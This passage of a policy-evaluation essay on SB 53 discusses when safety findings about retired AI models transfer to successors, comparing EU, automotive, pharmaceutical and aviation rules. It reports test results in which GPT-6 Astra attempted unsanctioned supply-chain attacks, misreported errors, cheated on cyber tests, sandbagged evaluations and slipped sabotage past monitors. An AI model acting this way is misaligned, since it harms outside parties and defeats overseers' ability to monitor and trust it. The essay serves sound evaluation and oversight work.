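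Pearl and Bareinboim recommend drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking each place where the two groups might differ. Leaving a place unmarked means assuming that the same mechanism operates there in both groups. For SB 53, an evaluator might mark the mix of models and the skill of the testers, but leave the companies' fear of fines unmarked. A critic can then challenge that omission. If the evaluator had to mark every place, there would be no basis for applying one group's results to the other.

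The simple formula also fails when the law itself changes the mix of models. Suppose that, without a law, chat models fail 30% of severe tests and agents fail 50%. The law lowers these rates to 20% and 48%, which are the same effects of 10 and 2 points as before. But it also makes agents expensive to release, so they make up 50% of the successors instead of the 90% there would have been otherwise. (These numbers are invented too.)

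without the law: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 48%

with the law: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 48 = 34%

The failure rate falls by 14 points, a larger drop than the law produces within either type. The formula would give only 2.8 points with the first mix and 6 with the second, because it leaves out the benefit of having fewer agents. In such a case, the evaluator has to estimate both mixes and calculate an average for each.

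### New kinds of model

Overlap means that every kind of model in the new group was also in the group studied. Without overlap, the formula requires an effect that nobody has measured.

Suppose the successors in the invented example are 10% chat models, 40% long-running agents and 50% a new type, such as teams of agents that divide work. The two known types contribute a fall of 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 points. If the duty could change the new type's flaw rate by up to 10 points in either direction, the new type contributes up to 5 points either way. The overall effect could then be anywhere from a fall of 6.8 points to a rise of 3.2.

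The whole width of this range comes from the new type, so more data on the old types would not narrow it, but an assumption would. If the evaluator can defend assuming that the duty never makes a model worse, the effect is a fall of between 1.8 and 6.8 points. If the evaluator can also assume that the duty helps the new type no more than it helps single agents, the range narrows to between 1.8 and 2.8 points. To defend this second assumption, the evaluator needs to explain why the duty works. For instance, testing may help agents less because testers can check only a small part of what an agent does. A team of agents does even more, so the duty would probably help it even less.

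Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that overlap always fails in the end, because researchers have data only from the past and want to apply them to the future. His example is government censorship before the Arab Spring. Studies from before the mid-2000s could not show how censorship works on a population with smartphones, however many people they included, because none of those people had a smartphone. One remedy is to restrict the conclusion to groups that appear in both periods, which Munger calls the least satisfying approach. In the invented example, this would leave the legislature with no answer for half of the new models.

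Munger also doubts that Pearl and Bareinboim have solved the problem. He considers their conditions too strict to be useful, though he finds the framework promising. Pearl and Bareinboim reasonably reply that any application of old results relies on assumptions of this kind, whether or not researchers state them. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". An evaluator who tells the legislature only that "results may not apply to future models" avoids criticism but doesn't help legislators decide.

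*Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to a later article by Munger, suggests that his conclusions may be too pessimistic for research in practice. His argument is strongest against analysts who refuse to make strong assumptions. Evaluators of AI laws will have to make some strong assumptions, but they can at least report how their results change with each one.

### The same duty and the same measure

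A legal duty can affect a new model differently from its predecessor even if the wording stays the same. Suppose a law requires 10 days of outside testing. Testers can hold thousands of conversations with a chat model in that time, but an agent may need far longer for each task. In one hacking test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that pace, ten days of nonstop testing would allow only five runs in a row. Testers could do several runs at once, but they might not do many at a median cost of $429 per successful run.

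The evaluator should record what companies did to comply, such as how many test runs outside testers completed and over how many days. If runs per model have dropped from thousands to a few dozen, the successors are in effect receiving a weaker treatment than the retired models did.

The outcome measure can also change unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes how capable a model appears to be and how fast the leading models appear to improve. If a 2025 model had an hour's worth of computing power for a test and its successor had a day's worth, a higher failure rate might come from the longer test.

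### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI ran one of the clearest tests of successive models, studying whether a model would attack outsiders to complete an assignment (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

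The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the tested model had to solve a hard hacking challenge with a specified set of permitted targets. Earlier attempts in the scenario had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and people involved, so no real system was at risk. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off.

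GPT-5.5 never tried to plant malicious code in an outside project. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Anyone who assumed Astra would behave like Sol would have underestimated its rate by a factor of more than four.

This result counts against the claim that Astra is as safe as Sol, at least in this kind of situation. It does not show whether SB 53 has the same effect on both models. OpenAI released all three models after the law took effect, so the rates would be consistent with the law having no effect or preventing a larger increase.

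Part of the increase may also be due to the test itself. Astra wrote more often than the older models that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues could not tell how much this affected the results. Astra also reported errors that did not exist, for example by counting a 64-character string as 63 characters, so its stated reasons may not have been its actual reasons for attacking. GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios, which makes its rate less certain. Some runs also reached their limit before the model had finished its attempt, so the rates could have been higher in a longer test.

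The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In the ten scenarios that had most often triggered the behavior in early testing, Astra tried to plant malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. The drop of about 44 percentage points is nearly twice the difference between Sol and Astra in the main results. If a tester had used the original instructions for one model and the clearer ones for its successor, they could not have told whether a difference in results came from the model or the wording.

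Other tests of the same two models gave mixed results. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and counted serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from several hacking tests. AISI tested whether models could take over a well-defended simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists the number of successful runs.

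| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to plant malicious code in outside software | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs | Help Net Security |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags | Socket |
| Solved long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% | Irregular |
| Evasion tasks | Almost the same as Astra | 52% | Irregular |
| Took over the Zero Energy network | No runs | 11 of 11 completed runs | Mathur |

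Astra was less safe than Sol in AISI's simulation and safer in OpenAI's. Both results could be right, because AISI designed its scenarios to leave the model no legitimate way to succeed, which seldom happens in ordinary coding tasks. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged less often overall but more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. The evaluator therefore needs to judge separately for each outcome whether results from a retired model apply to its successor.

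Some outcomes hardly change from one model to the next. AISI measured how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, for example by taking prohibited shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

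Safeguards can also improve greatly between model generations. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Evaluators can't assume that a successor will be either safer or more dangerous than the model it replaces.

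### Predicting past successors

An evaluator can check whether transport works by applying it to successions that have already happened:

1. Choose a past succession, such as the change from a company's 2026 models to its 2027 models.
2. Using only data on the older models and the new mix of types, predict the effect on the newer ones.
3. Estimate the effect on the newer models directly.
4. Record the error, and repeat for other successions.

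To predict a regime effect this way, the evaluator needs an estimate of the effect in each generation of models. Repeating an experiment on testing time could supply these estimates for one practice. In this invented example, the evaluator has run the experiment on five generations and predicted the effect in each of the last four from the estimate for the generation before. Each figure is the number of points by which 10 extra days of testing cut the serious-flaw rate.

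| Succession (invented) | Effect in older models | Prediction from formula | Effect found in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The formula, which adjusts for the mix of models, has an average error of 1 point. Applying the old effect unchanged would have given an average error of 1.75 points, so the adjustment helps. If it hadn't helped, the evaluator would have been sorting the models by the wrong feature.

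The formula also never underestimates the effect. Random errors would include some underestimates, so this pattern suggests that testing is becoming less effective within each type, for a reason the formula leaves out. The evaluator should look for that reason and report future predictions as probably too high. The largest error, 2 points, is a better guide to the risk of a bad prediction than the average error.

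Four successions are not many, and more thorough testing of each model would not make up for the small number. Munger describes a study by the economist Hunt Allcott of a programme tried in 10 places, with 508,000 households in all. When researchers used the results from those places to predict the effect in others, the error was about ten times as large as the usual margin of error would suggest. By contrast, Munger cites research on family size that drew on 166 combinations of country and year. Its predictions for a new country and year were generally unbiased once they were based on more than 50 combinations.

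No evaluator of SB 53 will have 50 generations of models. Evaluators can pool successions from different companies, but companies copy one another and use similar methods, so eight companies with four successions each will provide less information than 32 independent cases.

It also helps to write down predictions before a successor exists, because an evaluator who already knows the answer can adjust the model types until the formula fits. AISI made such a prediction about Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test it spent five months building. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did before the year ended. A setup mistake had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, which may explain part of the error. Even so, the example shows that experienced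 testers can badly misjudge the next generation.

Sometimes the evaluator can predict only the direction of an effect. In the invented experiment, testing reduced flaws in all five generations, even though the reduction fell from 9 points to 2. The claim that outside testing will probably still help is weaker than the claim that it will cut flaws by 2 points, but it is better supported and may be enough for a legislature deciding whether to keep the duty.

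### Why the two links age at different speeds

A law can make AI models safer by changing developers' practices. Its effect on practices may last longer than the practices' effect on safety. A company's response to a law depends on its managers, its lawyers and the size of the fines, and a new model changes none of these. How well a practice works, however, depends on the model.

OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

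Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law raises the share of a company's agent runs under monitoring from 50% to 90%, both for an old model and for its successor. The monitors catch 80% of dangerous actions by the old model and 30% of those by the successor. If each model attempts 100 dangerous actions, spread evenly over its runs, the law leads the company to catch this many more:

old model: 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32

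successor: 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12

The law's effect on how much the company monitors is 40 points both times, but its safety benefit falls by more than 60%. An evaluator who measured only monitoring would report that the law was working as well as before.

The real decline may be much smaller. OpenAI's findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, and in its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. OpenAI also extended its monitoring when it released Astra, which may have made up for some of the decline.

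Munger distinguishes changes in a population's composition from changes in the effect on each subgroup. Researchers can reweight old results if only the composition changes, which is what the transport formula does, but they have to measure the effect on a subgroup again if that effect changes. For a few years, results on how laws affect developers' practices may need little more than reweighting, but researchers will probably have to measure how those practices affect safety again with each generation of models.

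The first link can also weaken. If customers come to insist on outside testing, companies will do it with or without the law, and the regime effect on testing will shrink towards zero even though no company tests less. Some developers have also rewritten their safety frameworks within months. The evaluator should therefore test both links on past successions rather than assume that the first is stable.

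### Testing old and new models side by side

The best protection against a changed measure is to run the same test on the old and new models at the same time. AISI could compare Astra with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it still had access to the older models. It designed the test after a series of incidents in 2026 in which models took unauthorised action against real people, including one in July during its own evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes the July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. Few people would have thought of testing for such actions before 2026.

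Tests for a new danger will often be developed after the models that an evaluator wants to use as a baseline. According to Help Net Security, AISI says that finding failures that earlier models never showed is still an unsolved problem. If the old models are still available, the evaluator can at least check whether a newly discovered failure is new or had gone unnoticed, by running the new tests on them.

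The choice of scenarios can favour one model. OpenAI checks that Astra resists the attacks that worked in earlier testing periods, which is a sensible way to stop old flaws from returning. But a developer can train a new model against known attacks, so testing only those will make the successor look too good. Choosing scenarios because the successor behaves badly in them creates the opposite bias. Souly and colleagues chose their ten-scenario subset because Astra often behaved badly in it, and another set because Sol did. To compare the two models fairly, an evaluator should choose the scenarios before running either model, or use each model to choose the same number.

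### Keeping retired models available

Outside evaluators cannot retest retired models if developers delete them or stop giving outsiders access. A developer that keeps the weights preserves a baseline, but evaluators also need permission to run the models. Models with openly published weights are easier to retest because anyone who has saved a copy can use it.

The weights are also only part of a model version. To repeat a test from 2026, an evaluator needs the safeguards in place at the time, the instructions and tools the developer supplied, and the settings for reasoning effort. A version without the safeguards may be just as important. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and had access to Astra's full written reasoning, and a company that preserved only the public product could not offer either.

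Comparing a retired model with its successor also requires giving both the same test. Zero Energy ran on software with security updates from before September 2026, and an attack that worked on it might fail on a newer system. AISI also plans to correct the mistake that gave the models extra access. A 2027 model's score on the corrected version will not be comparable with Astra's 11 out of 11. AISI would need to retest Astra on that version or keep a copy of the original to test the newer model.

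Storing a dangerous model creates a risk of theft, particularly if its safeguards are off. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping old models encrypted and letting evaluators run tests on the company's own computers. They also don't need to keep every version ready for use, because one model per company, capability tier and year would be enough for many comparisons. Eight companies, two tiers and the four years from 2025 to 2028 would require at most 64 models.

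The archive helps the evaluator keep the measure constant, which is only one of the conditions for applying a retired model's results to its successors. Even a perfect archive would not show what the successors would have been like without the law, because a comparison between a 2025 model and a 2028 model still includes drift.

### Setting an expiry date

Findings about AI models go out of date, so an evaluator should say when each finding is likely to expire. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. That advice came after the capabilities had changed, and an expiry date set in advance would be more useful to a legislature.

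*Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* develops statistical bounds on how the uncertainty of an estimated effect grows over time. An evaluator could use a simpler version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mid-2027 data show that a testing requirement cuts flaws by 8 points, give or take 3, and that errors in past predictions about successor models suggest this margin grows by 2 points a year. By the end of 2029, two and a half years later, the margin would be 8 points, and the evaluator could no longer conclude that the requirement reduces flaws.

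The expiry date should also depend on the decision the finding informs. If the legislature thinks the duty is worthwhile only if it cuts flaws by at least 2 points, the finding expires when the margin reaches 6 points. The margin reaches that level after a year and a half, at the end of 2028, just as the evaluator delivers the report. The legislature would then need newer data before relying on the finding.

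A date alone is not enough, because models do not improve on a fixed schedule. The evaluator should also name events that would end a finding's validity early, such as an amendment to the legal duty or the spread of a new type of model. In the earlier example of overlap, the known types consisted of one chat model for every four agents, so the duty cut their flaw rate by an average of 3.6 points. If the new type's share of the successors is s, and its effect could be up to 10 points in the wrong direction, the duty is certain to help on average only while:

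3.6 × (1 − s) > 10 × s

This holds while s is below about 26%. The evaluator could therefore tell the legislature to stop relying on the finding once the new type makes up a quarter of releases, whenever that happens.

Findings in the same report can stay valid for different lengths of time. An estimate of SB 53's effect on how long companies test might hold for three years, while an estimate of testing's effect on flaws might need checking with each generation of models. The records behind both estimates stay useful for longer. Munger argues that plain descriptions hold up better over time than estimates of cause and effect, and that researchers cannot go back and collect data they later wish they had. A dated record of how many flaws testers found in each 2027 model will still be accurate in 2035, and a later evaluator may use it to answer a question nobody is asking yet.

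## How regulators reuse a test result after a product changes

Regulators have long had to decide whether an old test result still covers a product that has since changed. Requiring every test again after each change would make a small improvement as expensive to approve as a new product, but regulators would miss new dangers if they accepted old results too readily. The EU's Code of Practice has a rule on this for AI models, and there are much older rules for cars, medicines and aircraft. All four can help an evaluator of SB 53 decide what to do with results from retired models.

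### The EU rule for similar models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) allows a developer to skip some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the safe reference model. The developer compares one version of each model, one risk at a time, so a new model may qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

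Appendix 2 of the Code sets three conditions for the reference model:

1. The developer has completed a full risk assessment of it, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code can skip this step.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a developer's own models. It also presumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
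3. The developer has no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After looking for risks afresh, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark. The developer may ignore negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
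3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other good reason to think the risk has risen.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

Most importantly, a developer whose model qualifies does not need an outside evaluation before release. After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated report that it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months on its most capable models. It still has to assess the model itself, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how the models meet the conditions.

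If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover a dangerous ability in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. At the recent pace of releases, a model could keep an exemption based on a discredited comparison for its whole time as a company's leading product. However, the developer must update its report sooner if the discovery undermines its case that the new model is safe. The Code also requires it to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail, which are similar to the expiry conditions an evaluator might attach to a finding.

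### Where the EU rule is weak

The exception for models that predate the Code could cover some very capable ones. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of advanced models then on the EU market. Each could be a reference model if it meets the other two conditions, even if nobody has assessed it as the Code prescribes. In that case, the comparison would show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, but not that either is safe. The exception presumably exists because no developer would otherwise have had a reference model when the Code came out.

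The benchmark condition excludes most successors that are more capable. But the Code refers to benchmarks relevant to each risk, not general ability. A developer that filtered hazardous biology out of the training data could release a model that is more capable overall but scores lower on biology, and that model might reasonably qualify where biological risk is concerned.

Benchmarks of ability also say little about how a model behaves. A weaker model can be more reckless than a stronger one, and the Code leaves this danger mostly to the condition about known differences. What a developer knows depends on how hard it has looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model takes a dangerous action in 2% of its runs and the reference model never does. The chance that the developer sees no dangerous action in n independent runs is 0.98ⁿ:

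50 runs: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

300 runs: 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

A developer that stops after 50 runs has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no difference. It may then be exempt from the outside evaluation that would have been most likely to detect it. The Code requires rigorous internal tests and a safety margin, but it sets no minimum number of runs.

Another weakness is that small differences could add up. If each new version is allowed to score one point higher than the last, the sixth could score six points higher than the original, even though no single comparison found a difference of more than one point. The Code would prevent this if it allowed only fully assessed models to be references. Its wording suggests that it does, since it describes exempt models as having skipped parts of the full assessment, but it does not expressly bar them from being references.

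### A smaller sibling and a more capable successor

In this invented example, a developer has fully assessed its leading model. It then releases a cheaper sibling and, later, a more capable successor.

| Invented example | Reference model | Smaller sibling | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark | 60% | 45% | 59% |
| Hacking benchmark | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| New way to cause harm | | None foreseen | Long cyberattacks without human help |
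| Other known differences | | None that matter | Works unsupervised for days |
| Does it qualify? | | Yes, for both risks | Not for cyberattacks, perhaps for biology |

The rule best suits models like the sibling, but the sibling could still fail to qualify if the developer published its weights, because customers could then remove the safeguards. The successor clearly needs outside evaluation for cyberattacks. Its biology score is slightly lower than the reference model's, but an assistant that works for days might help somebody plan a weapon in ways a short benchmark does not measure. The developer would have to explain why the ability to work for days does not matter before claiming the exemption for biology.

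These exemptions can distort an evaluator's data. Suppose a company releases two leading models and two siblings in 2025, and outsiders test all four. In 2028 it releases two leading models and six siblings, and outsiders test only the leading models because the siblings are exempt. The share of releases with outside testing falls from 100% to 25%, although the company still complies with the Code and tests its leading models as thoroughly as before. The evaluator should record which releases were exempt and report them separately.

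### Cars: reusing the worst case

American carmakers can reuse emissions results from one model year to the next. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Carryover of certification data*, a manufacturer may submit data from a similar, already certified vehicle instead of testing a new one. The old data must represent a "worst case or equivalent" for every relevant pollutant. The same applies to data on how quickly a vehicle's emissions worsen with age.

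In a hypothetical example, the limit for a pollutant is 50 milligrams per kilometre, and last year's heaviest version of a car emitted 40. A lighter version with the same engine and exhaust system should emit no more than that, so the manufacturer can reuse the result as an upper bound on the lighter car's emissions. A version with a more powerful engine might emit 55, so the manufacturer would have to run a new test.

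The manufacturer decides whether the old data qualify, using "good engineering judgment". Before certifying the new vehicle, the Environmental Protection Agency may ask for evidence that the vehicle's catalyst, which cleans the exhaust, runs no hotter than the old one did. Heat wears catalysts out, so this evidence lets the agency check a cause of deterioration without waiting years for the car to age. An AI evaluator could similarly ask for a measurement of something that makes models harder to control, such as how long a new agent runs between human checks. A stricter parallel emissions rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller, lets manufacturers reuse data only with the agency's prior written approval.

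### Medicines: checking whether the tests are good enough

Manufacturers of biological medicines, such as proteins grown in living cells, often change their production process. A new process may alter the protein slightly, so clinical trials of the old version may no longer apply. The European Medicines Agency's guideline *ICH Topic Q 5 E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005) requires the two versions to be "highly similar", though not identical. The manufacturer also has to know enough to predict that any differences will not make the medicine less safe or effective.

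The manufacturer starts with laboratory tests of the product and, as EMA (2007) explains, adds non-clinical studies (in animals, for example) and clinical trials only as necessary. The guideline describes five possible results:

| Result of the laboratory comparison | What the manufacturer does next |
|---|---|
| Highly similar, with no harm foreseen | Treats the versions as comparable |
| Apparently similar, but the tests could have missed a difference that matters | Considers better tests, or non-clinical or clinical studies |
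| Some differences, but good evidence that they are harmless | Treats the versions as comparable |
| Some differences, and harm is possible | Considers non-clinical or clinical studies, since more laboratory tests are unlikely to settle the matter |
| Large differences | Treats the versions as not comparable |

The medicines guideline improves most on the AI Code in the second row. A manufacturer that finds no difference with weak tests has to consider stronger ones. Under the AI Code, a developer in the same position knows of no difference, and only the general requirements for rigour and a safety margin could prevent an exemption.

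The guideline also warns that a manufacturer's routine tests are generally not enough, because they are designed to confirm that ordinary batches meet the usual standard rather than to describe the product fully. If a new process could introduce a new impurity, the manufacturer may need a new test to detect it. The manufacturer may also measure one property by several methods based on different principles, since one method may detect a change that another misses. AI developers' lightweight benchmarks are much like these routine tests, and a developer that gives a model a new ability, such as directing other agents, may need a test designed for that ability.

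Manufacturers should set the criteria for similarity before comparing the products, and look for gradual drift over a series of changes. Checking for drift addresses the problem of six small steps in the AI example. The guideline applies only when a single manufacturer can compare the old and new products directly. An AI evaluator can make that comparison only if the old model is still available.

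### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, *Designation of applicable regulations*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, normally requires the change and any area it affects to meet the latest safety standards. The manufacturer may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it does not affect the part in question, or that meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change always counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. Another section, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, requires the manufacturer to apply for a new certificate if the change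 is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

The FAA adopted its present approach in 2000 because small changes had been accumulating into major differences from the original product, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). The FAA therefore has to consider each change together with earlier ones when deciding whether the change is significant, but this requirement did not prevent the approach's most serious failure.

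The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Its engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with those earlier aircraft. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft were about to stall.

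The sensor measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed this sensing system from the previous generation of 737s, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. None of the new features affected the system either, so the rule did not cover it. But MCAS depended on its readings, so an old kind of fault could now push the aircraft's nose down. Among the old parts, the rule covered only those that a change affected, so the reviewers recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the process.

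They found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or how the aircraft's systems and crew worked together. An evaluator who checked only whether Boeing had complied would have recorded a success.

MCAS also changed during development. According to the reviewers' covering letter, it went from a fairly benign system to a much more aggressive one after Boeing adapted software designed for high-speed turns to also work at low speeds. A safety finding about the early version would have been a poor guide to the final one, even though both had the same name.

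Reliance on the earlier design's approval was one of several causes. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, also blamed faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, Boeing's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the FAA. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required new flight control software and an alert for pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

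A similar problem could arise with AI safeguards. If a developer keeps the same monitoring software for a new model, it could truthfully report that the monitor has not changed. But the new model may be better at hiding its intentions, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, so the evaluator should test the old monitor with the new model instead of relying on earlier results.

### How the four rules compare

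| Rule | What carries over | What somebody checks again | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models (EU Code) | The judgment that the reference model's risk is acceptable | Possible harms, lightweight benchmarks and known differences | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| Vehicle emissions | Test data from a similar vehicle, as a worst case | Catalyst temperatures, if the agency asks | The manufacturer |
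| Biological medicines | Clinical evidence from the old process | The product's properties, with non-clinical or clinical studies if needed | The manufacturer, which presents its evidence to the regulator |
| Aircraft | Approval of parts that the change does not affect | The change and the areas it affects | The FAA |

The last column can be misleading, because the organisation that formally decides may rely on somebody else's analysis. The FAA makes the findings under the aircraft rule, but AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that reviewers concluded the agency had delegated too much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. For AI models, the developer does most of the analysis and also avoids the cost of outside evaluation if it finds the models similar. The developer may well be right, but an evaluator has good reason to ask an independent tester to repeat part of the comparison.

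### Findings about products and effects of laws

All four rules let regulators reuse findings about a product, such as how much a car pollutes or whether a medicine is safe, but none was designed for findings about the effect of a law.

The carmakers' method of using a worst case is especially unsuitable for measuring a law's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator knows only that a successor would fail at most 20% of severe tests without a law and at most 12% with it. The law could then lower the failure rate by as much as 20 points (from 20% to 0%) or raise it by as much as 12 (from 0% to 12%), so the 8-point difference between the two limits is not a reliable estimate of its effect.

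A regulator can also cautiously assume that a product is as dangerous as its worst version. An evaluator has no equally safe assumption about a law's effect, because overstating it may lead the legislature to keep a useless duty, and understating it may lead to the repeal of a useful one.

### A checklist for accepting an old result

An evaluator can still use the older rules to examine the evidence for a claim that an old result applies to a new model. If the evaluator cannot complete one of these steps, the report should say so beside the result.

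1. Establish whether the result is about a model's safety or a law's effect. For an effect, check the conditions for transport too, because similar models are not enough.
2. Identify the exact version that testers examined, with its safeguards, and find out whether anyone assessed it fully.
3. List everything the developer has changed, then list the unchanged safeguards and tools on which the new parts depend. Test the two together.
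4. Ask whether the old tests could detect the new model's likely failures, and how many runs the testers completed. Add new tests for new abilities.
5. Compare the new model with the last one that had a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor.
6. Check whether the old figure is an estimate or a worst case, and do not subtract one worst case from another.
7. Find out who did the analysis and what they would have had to do if they had found the models different. Have an independent tester repeat a sample.
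8. Write down which discoveries would make the old result unusable, and set a deadline for new tests if one of them occurs.
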